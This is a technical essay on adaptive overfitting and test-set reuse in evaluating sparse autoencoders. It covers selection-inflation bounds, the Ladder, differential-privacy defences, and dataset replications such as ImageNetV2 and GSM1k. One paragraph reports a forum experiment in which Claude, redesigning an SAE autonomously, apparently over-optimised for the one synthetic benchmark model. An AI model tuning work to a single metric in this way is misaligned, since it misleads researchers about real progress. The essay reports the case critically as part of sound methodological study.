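The difference between the vote and the best single classifier comes from the number of classifiers that could have ended up in each position. The best single classifier is one of 60 that existed before the attacker saw any score. The vote is one of $2^{60}$ possible votes, one for each pattern of reversals. The earlier bound on selection inflation, $\sqrt{\ln m / 2n}$ for $m$ candidates, applies to both cases:

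| Final submission | Candidates, $m$ | Bound on the inflation | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 60 | 60 | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Vote of 60 | $2^{60}$ | 26.3 points | 13.9 points |

Going from $k$ candidates to $2^k$ replaces $\log k$ with $k$ under the square root, and this is the exponential loss.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) extends the count to every possible analyst by drawing a tree. The root is the analyst's first submission. Its accuracy on $n$ test examples can take $n+1$ values, so the root has $n+1$ branches, each leading to whatever the analyst would submit next after seeing that value. After $k$ submissions, the tree contains at most $(n+1)^k$ classifiers. The tree depends on how the analyst would react to each score, but not on the scores the test set actually gives. Its classifiers therefore form a list fixed in advance, and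 the bound for fixed lists gives a largest error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log(n+1)}{n}}$$

Apart from the logarithm, the majority vote already reaches this limit.

### Searching a fixed list of settings

For an SAE search, the bound depends on how many different classifiers the tree contains. Suppose a researcher is choosing among 4 layers, 3 widths and 5 values of L0. They test the four layers at a default width and L0 and keep the best layer, then test the other two widths there and keep the best width, then test the other four values of L0. The search is adaptive because each stage depends on earlier test scores, but every path through the tree leads to SAEs from the same grid of 60. With 300 examples, the bound is therefore still 8.3 points.

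Dwork and colleagues point out that if a sample is large enough to give accurate answers for every function in a class, it does not matter whether the analyst picks from that class adaptively. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a practical method for reusing test data. It also proves that results stay valid when a short description is enough to specify them, and naming one SAE out of 60 takes 5.9 bits.

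Searching in stages inflates the winning score less than testing the whole grid does, because it tests only 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 SAEs instead of 60. If all the SAEs have a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors, the expected inflation is 3.6 points for the staged search and 5.4 for the whole grid.

The same reasoning applies to a program that uses past results to decide which setting to try next, as long as it chooses from a fixed list. The list can be long, since even 10,000 settings raise the bound only to 12.4 points. But it has to include everything the researcher might change in response to the scores, such as the number of latents in the probe or the way of averaging over tokens. The researcher must also specify how to train each SAE and probe without using the test labels.

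Tuning settings on the test set is therefore adaptive overfitting only in a limited sense. Choosing the winner by test score causes selection inflation, but the scores do not affect which SAEs are on the list, so the inflation grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. Such a search cannot produce errors of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, whatever sequence the researcher tries the settings in.

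### When the scores lead to a new SAE

The protection ends when the researcher uses the scores to build a classifier that was not on the list, such as a majority vote of the ten highest-scoring probes. There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten probes out of 60, so specifying the vote takes 36 bits, and the bound rises from 8.3 points to 20.

Or the researcher might change the SAE's architecture after seeing the ten scores from the search in stages. An accuracy on 300 examples can take 301 values, so there are $301^{10}$ possible sets of ten scores, and each could have led to a different architecture. The bound for the new SAE is 31 points.

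These bounds describe the worst case, and an ordinary researcher is unlikely to come near them. Someone who concludes from ten scores that wider SAEs seem better has used very little of the information in those scores. Unlike the majority vote, training a wider SAE also gives no direct way to fit the chance features of 300 particular sentences. The theory shows that large errors become possible once new designs depend on old scores, but not how large the errors are in practice.

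Researchers have started to give this open-ended search to AI agents, which can try many more ideas than a person can. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes a project that instructs coding agents to start from SAEBench and improve SAEs by changing any useful part, including the encoder, the loss and the optimiser. No list made in advance could cover everything an agent might try. The instructions do call for improvement on held-out data and in two families of language models.

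The forum post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* describes another experiment, in which the AI model Claude repeatedly redesigned an SAE to raise its score on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of artificial activations. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.97, but the post's author suspects that Claude was over-optimising for the one artificial model that generates the activations. Testing on new activations from that artificial model would not reveal this problem, because a design can suit the model's structure as well as a particular sample. The author therefore planned to test the design on artificial models with different properties.

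### Adding noise to the scores

The majority vote works because the attacker sees exact scores. If whoever runs the test adds random noise to each score, the attacker will reverse some classifiers it should have kept. When the added noise is as large as the sampling noise, the majority vote of the 60 classifiers scores about 60% instead of 64%.

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a general defence using differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Its noise ensures that replacing a single example hardly changes the probability of any answer. They proved that an analyst who sees only such answers cannot easily construct a query whose sample average is far from the truth. The table shows how the number of test examples needed for a fixed accuracy grows with the number of queries, leaving out constants and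 smaller factors:

| Queries | Answers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Exact averages | $\log k$ |
| Adaptive | Exact averages | $k$ |
| Adaptive | Averages with noise | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Adaptive, in $r$ rounds | Partly from fresh data in each round | $r \log k$ |
| Adaptive | A method with unlimited computing time | $\log k$ times the number of yes-or-no attributes per example |

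The fourth row shows that the number of rounds can matter more than the number of queries. A researcher who tests 60 SAEs, studies the scores and then designs another 60 has used only two rounds.

If noise is added to each answer, $n$ examples are enough to answer about $n^2$ adaptive queries accurately. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to many more than $n^3$. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to the order of $n^2$, so no efficient method can do much better than adding noise. Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

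In the proofs, an analyst who knows the distribution tries to find out which examples are in the sample. The analyst's queries use a fingerprinting code, originally designed to trace an illegal copy of a film to the person who leaked it, and accurate answers to them reveal the examples. Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers the examples one at a time with about $n^2$ queries each, while Steinke and Ullman's recovers nearly all of them with about $n^2$ queries in total. Once the analyst knows almost the whole sample, they can easily write a query for which it is unrepresentative. Encryption hides how each query behaves outside the sample, so the method answering the queries cannot use that information to avoid revealing the sample.

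With 300 test examples, $n^2$ is 90,000. The proofs also assume an analyst who knows the distribution and tries to cause errors. They limit what a testing service can guarantee to every possible user, but they give no reason to expect that a few hundred SAE experiments run without that aim would make a test set unreliable.

### The Ladder

Someone tuning a model doesn't need an accurate score for every attempt, only for the best one so far. Blum and Hardt use this to get around the hardness results. Their method, the Ladder, keeps a current best score and a step size $\eta$. When a new classifier arrives, the Ladder compares its test accuracy with the current best:

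$$R_t = \begin{cases} \text{accuracy of } f_t \text{, rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if it exceeds } R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The analyst sees only $R_t$. If the classifier does not clearly beat the record, the analyst sees the old record again and learns neither the new score nor how close it came.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a step of two points allows only about 50 new records, however many classifiers the analyst submits. To describe everything the analyst has learned, it is enough to list which submissions set a record and what each record was. The tree of possible submissions is therefore much smaller than with exact scores, and Blum and Hardt prove that the reported record is within about

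$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true accuracy of the best classifier so far. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even if the analyst fixes all the classifiers in advance.

The Ladder's error grows slowly with $k$, but its guarantee is too loose to be useful for test sets of the size common in SAE probing. With 60 submissions and 300 examples, the expression equals 0.32, or 32 points, before any constant factor. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), which treats hyperparameter tuning and early stopping as the same problem of tracking the best model, adds noise to improve the rate to $(\log k)^{3/5}/n^{2/5}$. That still gives 24 points.

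The Ladder does better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack on 4,000 coin-flip labels. The vote appeared much better than chance when the attacker received nearly exact scores, but under a version of the Ladder that sets its step by a significance test, the vote's score was no further from 50% than the best of $k$ random classifiers would be. The Ladder works because new records quickly become rare (fewer than five, on average, among 60 random classifiers), which leaves the attacker few useful classifiers to combine. The Ladder also hardly changed the ranking when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on predicting photo quality.

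They suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder already. A typical SAE study differs because it produces a table of all 60 scores. A researcher can learn much more from a plot of accuracy against width than from the best score so far. That extra information cannot hurt a search over a fixed list, but it could influence the design of the next SAE.

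### Benchmarks with several scores

The Ladder assumes a single ranking. If a benchmark has several criteria, different users may weight them differently, and there can be a different best model for each weighting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out what this does to reuse. In their model, each round consists of a new submission and a request for some weighting of $d$ criteria. The benchmark replies only with an estimate of the best weighted score so far. For a fixed small error, the test set size needed for $k$ submissions is

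$$n = \begin{cases} \text{of order } \log k & \text{for any fixed } d \\ \text{of order } \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \ge C \log k \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Between these cases, the cost of adaptivity grows exponentially with $d$. A number of criteria of order $\log k$ is thus enough to remove the Ladder's advantage and bring back the $\sqrt{k}$ cost of answering every adaptive query. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies $\log k$ by 1.5 and $\sqrt{k}$ by 10.

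With several criteria, many more submissions can set a record. Suppose three models have errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. If a user weights the criteria equally, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5. If the user counts only the second criterion, the third model wins with an error of 0.1. Each model is best for some user when it is submitted, so the benchmark has to release new information each time. Allouah and Duchi show that with $d$ criteria, the number of successive winners can grow exponentially with $d$, even if each must win by a fixed margin. An analyst can then hide an arbitrary query inside each new winner and read the answer from its score. The $\sqrt{k}$ dependence remains even if the benchmark names only an approximately best model and gives no scores.

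The maximum number of successive leaders is much lower if users may look at only one criterion at a time. With a required margin of 5 points, one criterion allows at most 21, and 34 criteria consulted separately allow at most 681. The maximum grows in proportion to the number of criteria rather than exponentially.

To see whether the effect appears on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language-model tests with five to ten criteria each. Their submissions were routers, which sent each prompt at random to one of two language models. After up to 32,768 such submissions, the attacker combined the most promising routers by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw only new records on the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw the full results of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every criterion. The table shows how often the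 final router came first on the reused examples but not on held-out ones:

| Benchmark | Only overall records visible | Results on each criterion visible |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out examples. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

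SAE suites report enough scores for the theorem to be a concern. Chanin analysed 34 scores, while $\ln k$ is only about 14 for a million submissions, although nobody knows $C$ for such a suite. Many of the 34 are the same test with a different number of latents, so they are not all separate criteria. But even closely related scores can rank similar SAEs differently. Among Chanin's Matryoshka variants, the rankings from default probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. When rankings differ this much, almost any new variant can come first on some score, and part of the difference is noise.

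For a fixed list of SAEs, the extra scores widen the error margin only slightly. Sixty SAEs with 34 scores each give 2,040 scores. If each score were an average over 300 independent examples, the 95% margin would rise from 11.4 points with one score per SAE to 13.7 points with all 34. The wider margin also covers every weighted average of the scores, because the error of a weighted average is at most the largest error among the scores in it.

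The theorem matters more for the development of new SAE designs over several years, where, as Chanin describes, later work builds on whichever variant won. Designers can respond to any of the scores, and each can present a new design as the best under some combination of them. Fixing one weighting in advance reduces the problem to a single ranking again, however many scores the suite contains, but only if designers do not use the other scores to decide what to build next.

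## What happened when benchmark test sets were collected again

To measure how far test scores had drifted from true accuracy on benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, several groups collected new test data by the original procedure and scored existing models on it. Those models existed before the new data, so they cannot be overfitted to it.

If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test set, their scores should drop on the new one, and the most heavily tuned models should show the largest drops. The second prediction is a more useful check for this effect, because scores may also drop if the new test set is harder for reasons unrelated to tuning. The most heavily tuned models are usually the latest and highest-scoring ones, since each new design builds on what scored well before.

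### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) started with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Researchers had competed on its 10,000 test images for almost ten years. The photographs came from Tiny Images, a much larger collection of search-engine pictures sorted under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword so that they could reproduce the mix of subjects within each class. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, was "stealth bomber".

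One author then followed the original instructions for student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates from the unused images. A second author discarded the unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 2,000 new images. They ran no classifier on any of them until the set was complete, and then tested 30 models.

A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested slightly more CIFAR-10 models and repeated the exercise for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Most papers use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as a test set. Candidate images for the new test set came from Flickr, an image-hosting site, and were uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw 48 images at a time and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers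 judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each class, Recht and colleagues sampled ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. The resulting 10,000 images are known as ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues tested 66 models on them, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019).

Every model scored lower on the new images. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the models, with accuracies in percent:

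| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
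| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Sampling error cannot explain drops of this size, since accuracy measured on 10,000 new images has a margin of error of about one point. Ordinary selection cannot explain them either, because the earlier bound of $\sqrt{\ln m/2n}$ limits the inflation from picking the best of a million models on a fixed list to 1.2 points on 50,000 images and 2.6 points on 10,000. The drops must come from either much stronger adaptive overfitting or a difference between the old and new images.

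### Why the slope matters more than the drop

The rankings barely changed, and the new accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. In percent, the lines are

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}$$

To see what the slope reveals, suppose that a share $b$ of every point gained on the old test set is overfitting and that the new images cost every model $h$ points. If $g$ is any inflation that all the models share, then

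$$a_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,a_{\text{old}} - g - h$$

The slope would be 0.5 if half of all progress had been overfitting, and the line would be flat if all of it had been, because later models would be no better than earlier ones on new images. A harder test set lowers the line without flattening it. Both measured slopes are above 1, so the best models lost less accuracy than the weaker ones, whereas growing overfitting would have made them lose more.

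Even very small gains on the old test set could be real. Adding Cutout, a training method that hides part of each image, to one of the best CIFAR-10 models raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the old test set and by about 1.5 points on the new one. The best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points on the old test set to 8 on the new one.

However, slopes above 1 are not evidence of negative overfitting. The formula assumes that harder images lower every model's accuracy by the same number of points, which isn't true near 100%. A model with 98% accuracy is close to the borderline between right and wrong on few images, so a small increase in difficulty lowers its accuracy less than that of a model with 85%.

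Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this effect. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution, and each classifier has a skill. The chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(\text{skill} - \text{difficulty})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two accuracies then satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v$$

If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, $u$ is 1. For CIFAR-10, the strongest and weakest models in the table give a $u$ of 1.00, so a uniformly harder test set can produce the whole slope of 1.69 without overfitting or greater robustness in later models. For ImageNet, the best model and a much weaker one, whose accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, give 0.97. These two-point estimates are rough, but they suggest that overfitting hardly grew as scores improved. They do not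 support the stronger reading that each point gained on the old test set represented more than a point of real progress.

### The dispute over the ImageNet drop

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that classifiers are surprisingly sensitive to such small differences. As evidence, they assembled two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates by changing only how they used the workers' selections:

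| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of filter changed accuracy by 14 points, as much as the full range among the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and its close relatives. But the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been at least as easy as the original set. It remained unclear why accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on the matched set.

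*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching of selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy measurement, so choosing images by it leads to the same optimizer's curse as choosing models by a noisy score. The Flickr candidates had not been filtered, and many were poor examples of their class. When eight out of ten workers select an image from such a pool, its true selection frequency is probably somewhat lower than 80%. An ImageNet image with the same score comes from a pool that had already been filtered, so its true selection frequency is probably higher than the Flickr image's.

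Two piles of coins illustrate the problem, one of two-headed coins and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same recorded flips as the two-headed ones, so only new flips can show the difference.

A small formula shows how the bias depends on the number of workers, $n$. Suppose that the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that those of the old images follow one with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. The matched set is then a mixture in which only a share

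$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

has the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the unfiltered part is 29%. The real distributions are more complicated, but the direction of the bias is the same.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new images had earlier appeared to have the higher frequency. When they reran the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

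Reweighting the new images to match the selection frequencies of the old ones gives an estimate of the drop with properly matched images. When the frequencies were taken directly from the 40 judgements, the drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the noise in 40 judgements reduced it to 4.6. The final estimate, from a statistical model of the true frequencies, was 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

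The correction leaves much less of a drop for overfitting to explain, but it also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which makes some overfitting more plausible. A slope of 0.92 is within that margin, and by the simple formula it would mean that 8% of each gain was overfitting, or about two of the 26 points between AlexNet and the best model. The corrected data rule out a large amount of overfitting that grows as models improve, but not a small amount.

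The remaining 3.6 points could be adaptive overfitting, a further difference between the images, or both. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that some of it is still due to filtering, because the old images had to satisfy both the original workers and those in the replication, while the new images had to satisfy only those in the replication. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) also read the replications as showing mostly a change in the data, then measure the effect of test-set tuning in their own controlled experiment.

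### Inflation that every model shares

Re-collecting a test set cannot reveal inflation that is the same for every model, because the shared inflation $g$ and the extra difficulty $h$ appear in the formula for the line only as a sum. If tuning had raised every ImageNet score by three points, the new results would look the same as if the new images were three points harder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that testing for it would require new data from truly the same distribution, such as a random part of the original test set kept hidden for years.

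MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994, originally had 60,000 test digits. Its creators released only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow, and the other 50,000 were lost. Researchers used the released digits for 25 years without seeing the others. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the original scans had been processed and used this to recover the missing digits. They checked the reconstruction on the 10,000 known test digits, where the same network had an error of 0.82% on the originals and 0.81% on the copies.

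| Classifier | Error on the 10,000 released digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every error rate rose by less than half a percentage point, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The relative increases were larger. VGG-11 made 43% more errors on the recovered digits, while nearest neighbours, which has little to tune, made only 8% more. ResNet-18 made 24% more, about the same as the much older support vector machine, so newer models did not consistently have larger increases.

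The increases may also be partly luck. At an error rate of about 1%, chance moves the result on 10,000 digits by about 0.1 percentage points, so LeNet-5's rise of 0.26 is more than luck would usually produce. The other classifiers' rises add little independent evidence, because they were tested on the same digits and an easy sample would have helped them all. The released digits were also not a perfectly random sample. Half came from only 48 Census Bureau employees, although their handwriting was so clean that it caused few errors.

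The old digits still led to good choices of settings. The number of neighbours that did best on the released digits also did best on the recovered ones, and so did the two tuning values of the support vector machine. The exception was the size of the hidden layer, which was best at 700 units on the released digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones. But all sizes from 300 to 1,100 performed very similarly, so choosing the wrong one made almost no difference. Yadav and Bottou conclude that reuse had distorted the scores more than the comparisons between models.

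### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Machine learning competitions provide the same kind of hidden data on a much larger scale. Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Participants can submit predictions many times and see their public scores, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. A random split doesn't make either part systematically harder, so even if every submission's public score were inflated, the inflation would appear as a gap between the public and private scores.

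Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that used accuracy as the score. In 29 of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two points and was as often negative as positive. The other five had larger positive gaps:

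| Competition | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| Identifying floor surfaces from a robot's sensors | Split was not random |
| Decoding brain recordings | Only seven people in the test set, and a split by person |
| Telling text from non-text images | 90 public and 210 private examples |
| A beginners' competition in 2019 | 209 public and 209 private examples |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 400 public and 100 private examples |

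Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. The brain recordings, like the EEG study's Alzheimer's data, contained less information than you would expect from their number of examples.

Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions by public score, because an average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the few that participants had tuned most. In a competition on predicting insurance purchases, with over 24,000 submissions, this group's public scores were about one point higher than its private scores. In a speech recognition competition of similar size, the top group's private scores were higher. Statistical tests on the four largest competitions generally found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, most of all in the top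 group and least in each team's first submission. That pattern fits mild overfitting, but the tests assume that submissions are independent, and many participants use the same software and make similar errors.

Roelofs and colleagues have the strongest evidence for large test sets, and they suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. SAE probes often have a few hundred test examples, as did three of the five exceptions. A small test set didn't always lead to a large gap. For example, a Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 scored 1,634 submissions on 300 public images and was not among the exceptions. But its average gap includes every weak and early submission, so it does not show how far the highest public score was inflated. Unlike a researcher who reports the score used for tuning, Kaggle participants also have a reason to distrust small public gains, because they know that the private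 score decides the result.

### New questions for language models

Language models are trained on text from the internet, which may include the test questions. This leakage, often called contamination, can change the model itself, which may memorize the answers, while overfitting by selection only affects which of several finished models someone reports. Both inflate scores on the original test set but not on new questions, so a lower score on a re-collected test set could be due to either.

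Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, re-collected GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The team matched the old set on the estimated number of steps per solution and the size of the answers, and then checked whether the new problems were equally difficult:

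- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on text from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

The last check is especially useful because models cannot have memorised questions newer than their training text. If the new problems had been harder, these models should have scored lower on them too. But they were weak at mathematics, so their scores would not have shown a difference in difficulty that affects only stronger models.

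Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, and several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had not merely memorised answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

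To look for leaks, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test problems, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have seen in training. Models that assigned the problems higher probability also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Leaks therefore probably explain part of the overfitting, but several models did not fit the pattern. One model from the Mistral family had one of the largest drops although it assigned the problems fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them fairly high probability, and their training text was known to contain a few GSM8k problems, yet they had almost no drop.

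Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the final checkpoint by its benchmark score. Choosing a checkpoint this way could explain a drop of a few points, but probably not the largest drops. GSM8k has about 1,300 test problems, so by the earlier bound, choosing the best of 60 checkpoints inflates the score by at most 3.9 points on average, and choosing the best of 10,000 by at most 5.9. Checkpoints of the same model also make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be well below these limits.

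### What a new test set could show about one SAE search

A researcher can apply the same method to a single search over SAEs. In the earlier example, the researcher tests 60 equally good SAEs on 300 sentences, and errors with a correlation of 0.9 make the winner's score 1.7 points too high on average. If the researcher collects new sentences and tests only the winner, its score will probably fall. But the researcher can learn little from the size of the fall, because the old sentences may have been easy or hard for all 60 SAEs, which moves the winner's old score by about 2.2 points in either direction. The new sentences may differ in difficulty as well.

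Retesting all 60 SAEs and comparing the winner's drop with the average drop is more informative. The comparison cancels any luck that all the SAEs share and any extra difficulty that affects them equally. The winner should drop 1.7 points more than the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points with 300 new sentences and 0.5 with 1,200. This difference estimates the inflation from choosing among the 60. It would miss any inflation that all of them share, for instance if the researcher had already used the old sentences to decide how to build the probes.

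## Why reuse often does little harm, and whether the reasons hold for sparse autoencoders

Re-collected test sets show how well scores hold up after many groups have reused a benchmark for years, but not how much a single group raises its score by tuning on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues measured this directly by training 36,000 models and choosing among them in two ways. Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy by a tenth of a point to almost three points and hardly changed the ranking of the models. Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse does so little harm, but only some of them apply to a search over SAEs.

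### Choosing the same models on validation and test data

The experiment covered five classification benchmarks. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a version of the handwritten digits in which each example is a short one-dimensional signal. The other three came from GLUE, a collection of language tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For each benchmark, Fregonara and colleagues took eight networks and did the following 30 times with each:

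1. Draw a training set at random, and split the unused examples into a validation half and a test half.
2. Draw 30 settings at random, including the learning rate and the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy.

Let $T$ be the model with the highest test accuracy, $V$ the one with the highest validation accuracy, and $a$ the accuracy on the test half. Their measure is

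$$\text{gap} = a_T - a_V$$

This gap differs from selection inflation, which compares the winner's test score with its own true accuracy. The gap is never negative, and it is zero whenever the same model scores best on both halves, even if that model's test score is higher than its true accuracy. In this experiment, however, the two are equal on average. The halves are the same size and come from the same source, so $T$ and $V$ have the same expected true accuracy, and $V$'s test score is unbiased. With a smaller validation set, the gap would also include the accuracy lost by choosing less well.

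The table gives the average gap over the eight networks, in percentage points. For comparison, the fourth column gives the selection inflation calculated from the formula for 30 equally good settings with independent errors.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gap | Gap if settings were equal and independent | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 20% |
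| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 26% |

The measured gaps are between a quarter and a half of what equal, independent settings would produce. In at least 90% of the runs with no gap, the same setting was chosen on both halves. Fregonara and colleagues also report that the effect is statistically significant for all 40 combinations of network and benchmark, but a quantity that can't be negative passes such a test easily, so the size of the effect is more informative.

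They then retested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 re-collected images. The models chosen on test data averaged 86.12%, and those chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%. Tuning on the test set had therefore inflated the reported scores but produced models that were about as good.

### The case for open reporting

Many researchers tune and report on the same labels because the organisers of ImageNet and GLUE withhold the official test labels. The standard PyTorch example for ImageNet checks the model on the public validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should say openly that they do this, since tuning on test data inflates scores only slightly and the same model ranks first as when models are tuned on validation data. The two rankings were identical on three of the five benchmarks,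 and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places.

Their argument depends on everyone tuning in the same way. On MRPC, tuning just one network on the test set would raise its score by 1.3 points on average, which is larger than six of the seven gaps between neighbours in the ranking.

The rankings are also averages over 30 runs, whereas many papers report only one. The two best networks on MRPC differ by 0.27 points, and each network's score varies by about 1.3 points from run to run. Comparing single runs would put them in the wrong order about 44% of the time, even with proper validation. The stability of the averaged rankings therefore does not make a single comparison of two similar models reliable.

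Fregonara and colleagues stress that the gap was smaller than the variation between runs for most networks (35 of the 40 combinations). A gap that small is hard to notice in one run, but averaging over runs or tasks reduces the variation and leaves the inflation.

They name several limits. Random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, so Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning might overfit more. They tried only 30 settings per search, although a check with 100 settings on MNIST-1D gave a similar share of runs with no gap. The benchmarks cover only images, text and simple signals, and 30 runs per network leave wide margins of error. Each gap also comes from one search, not from years of reuse by many groups. The first limit matters least for a search over a fixed grid of SAEs, because the grid doesn't change with the scores either.

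### Models that make the same mistakes

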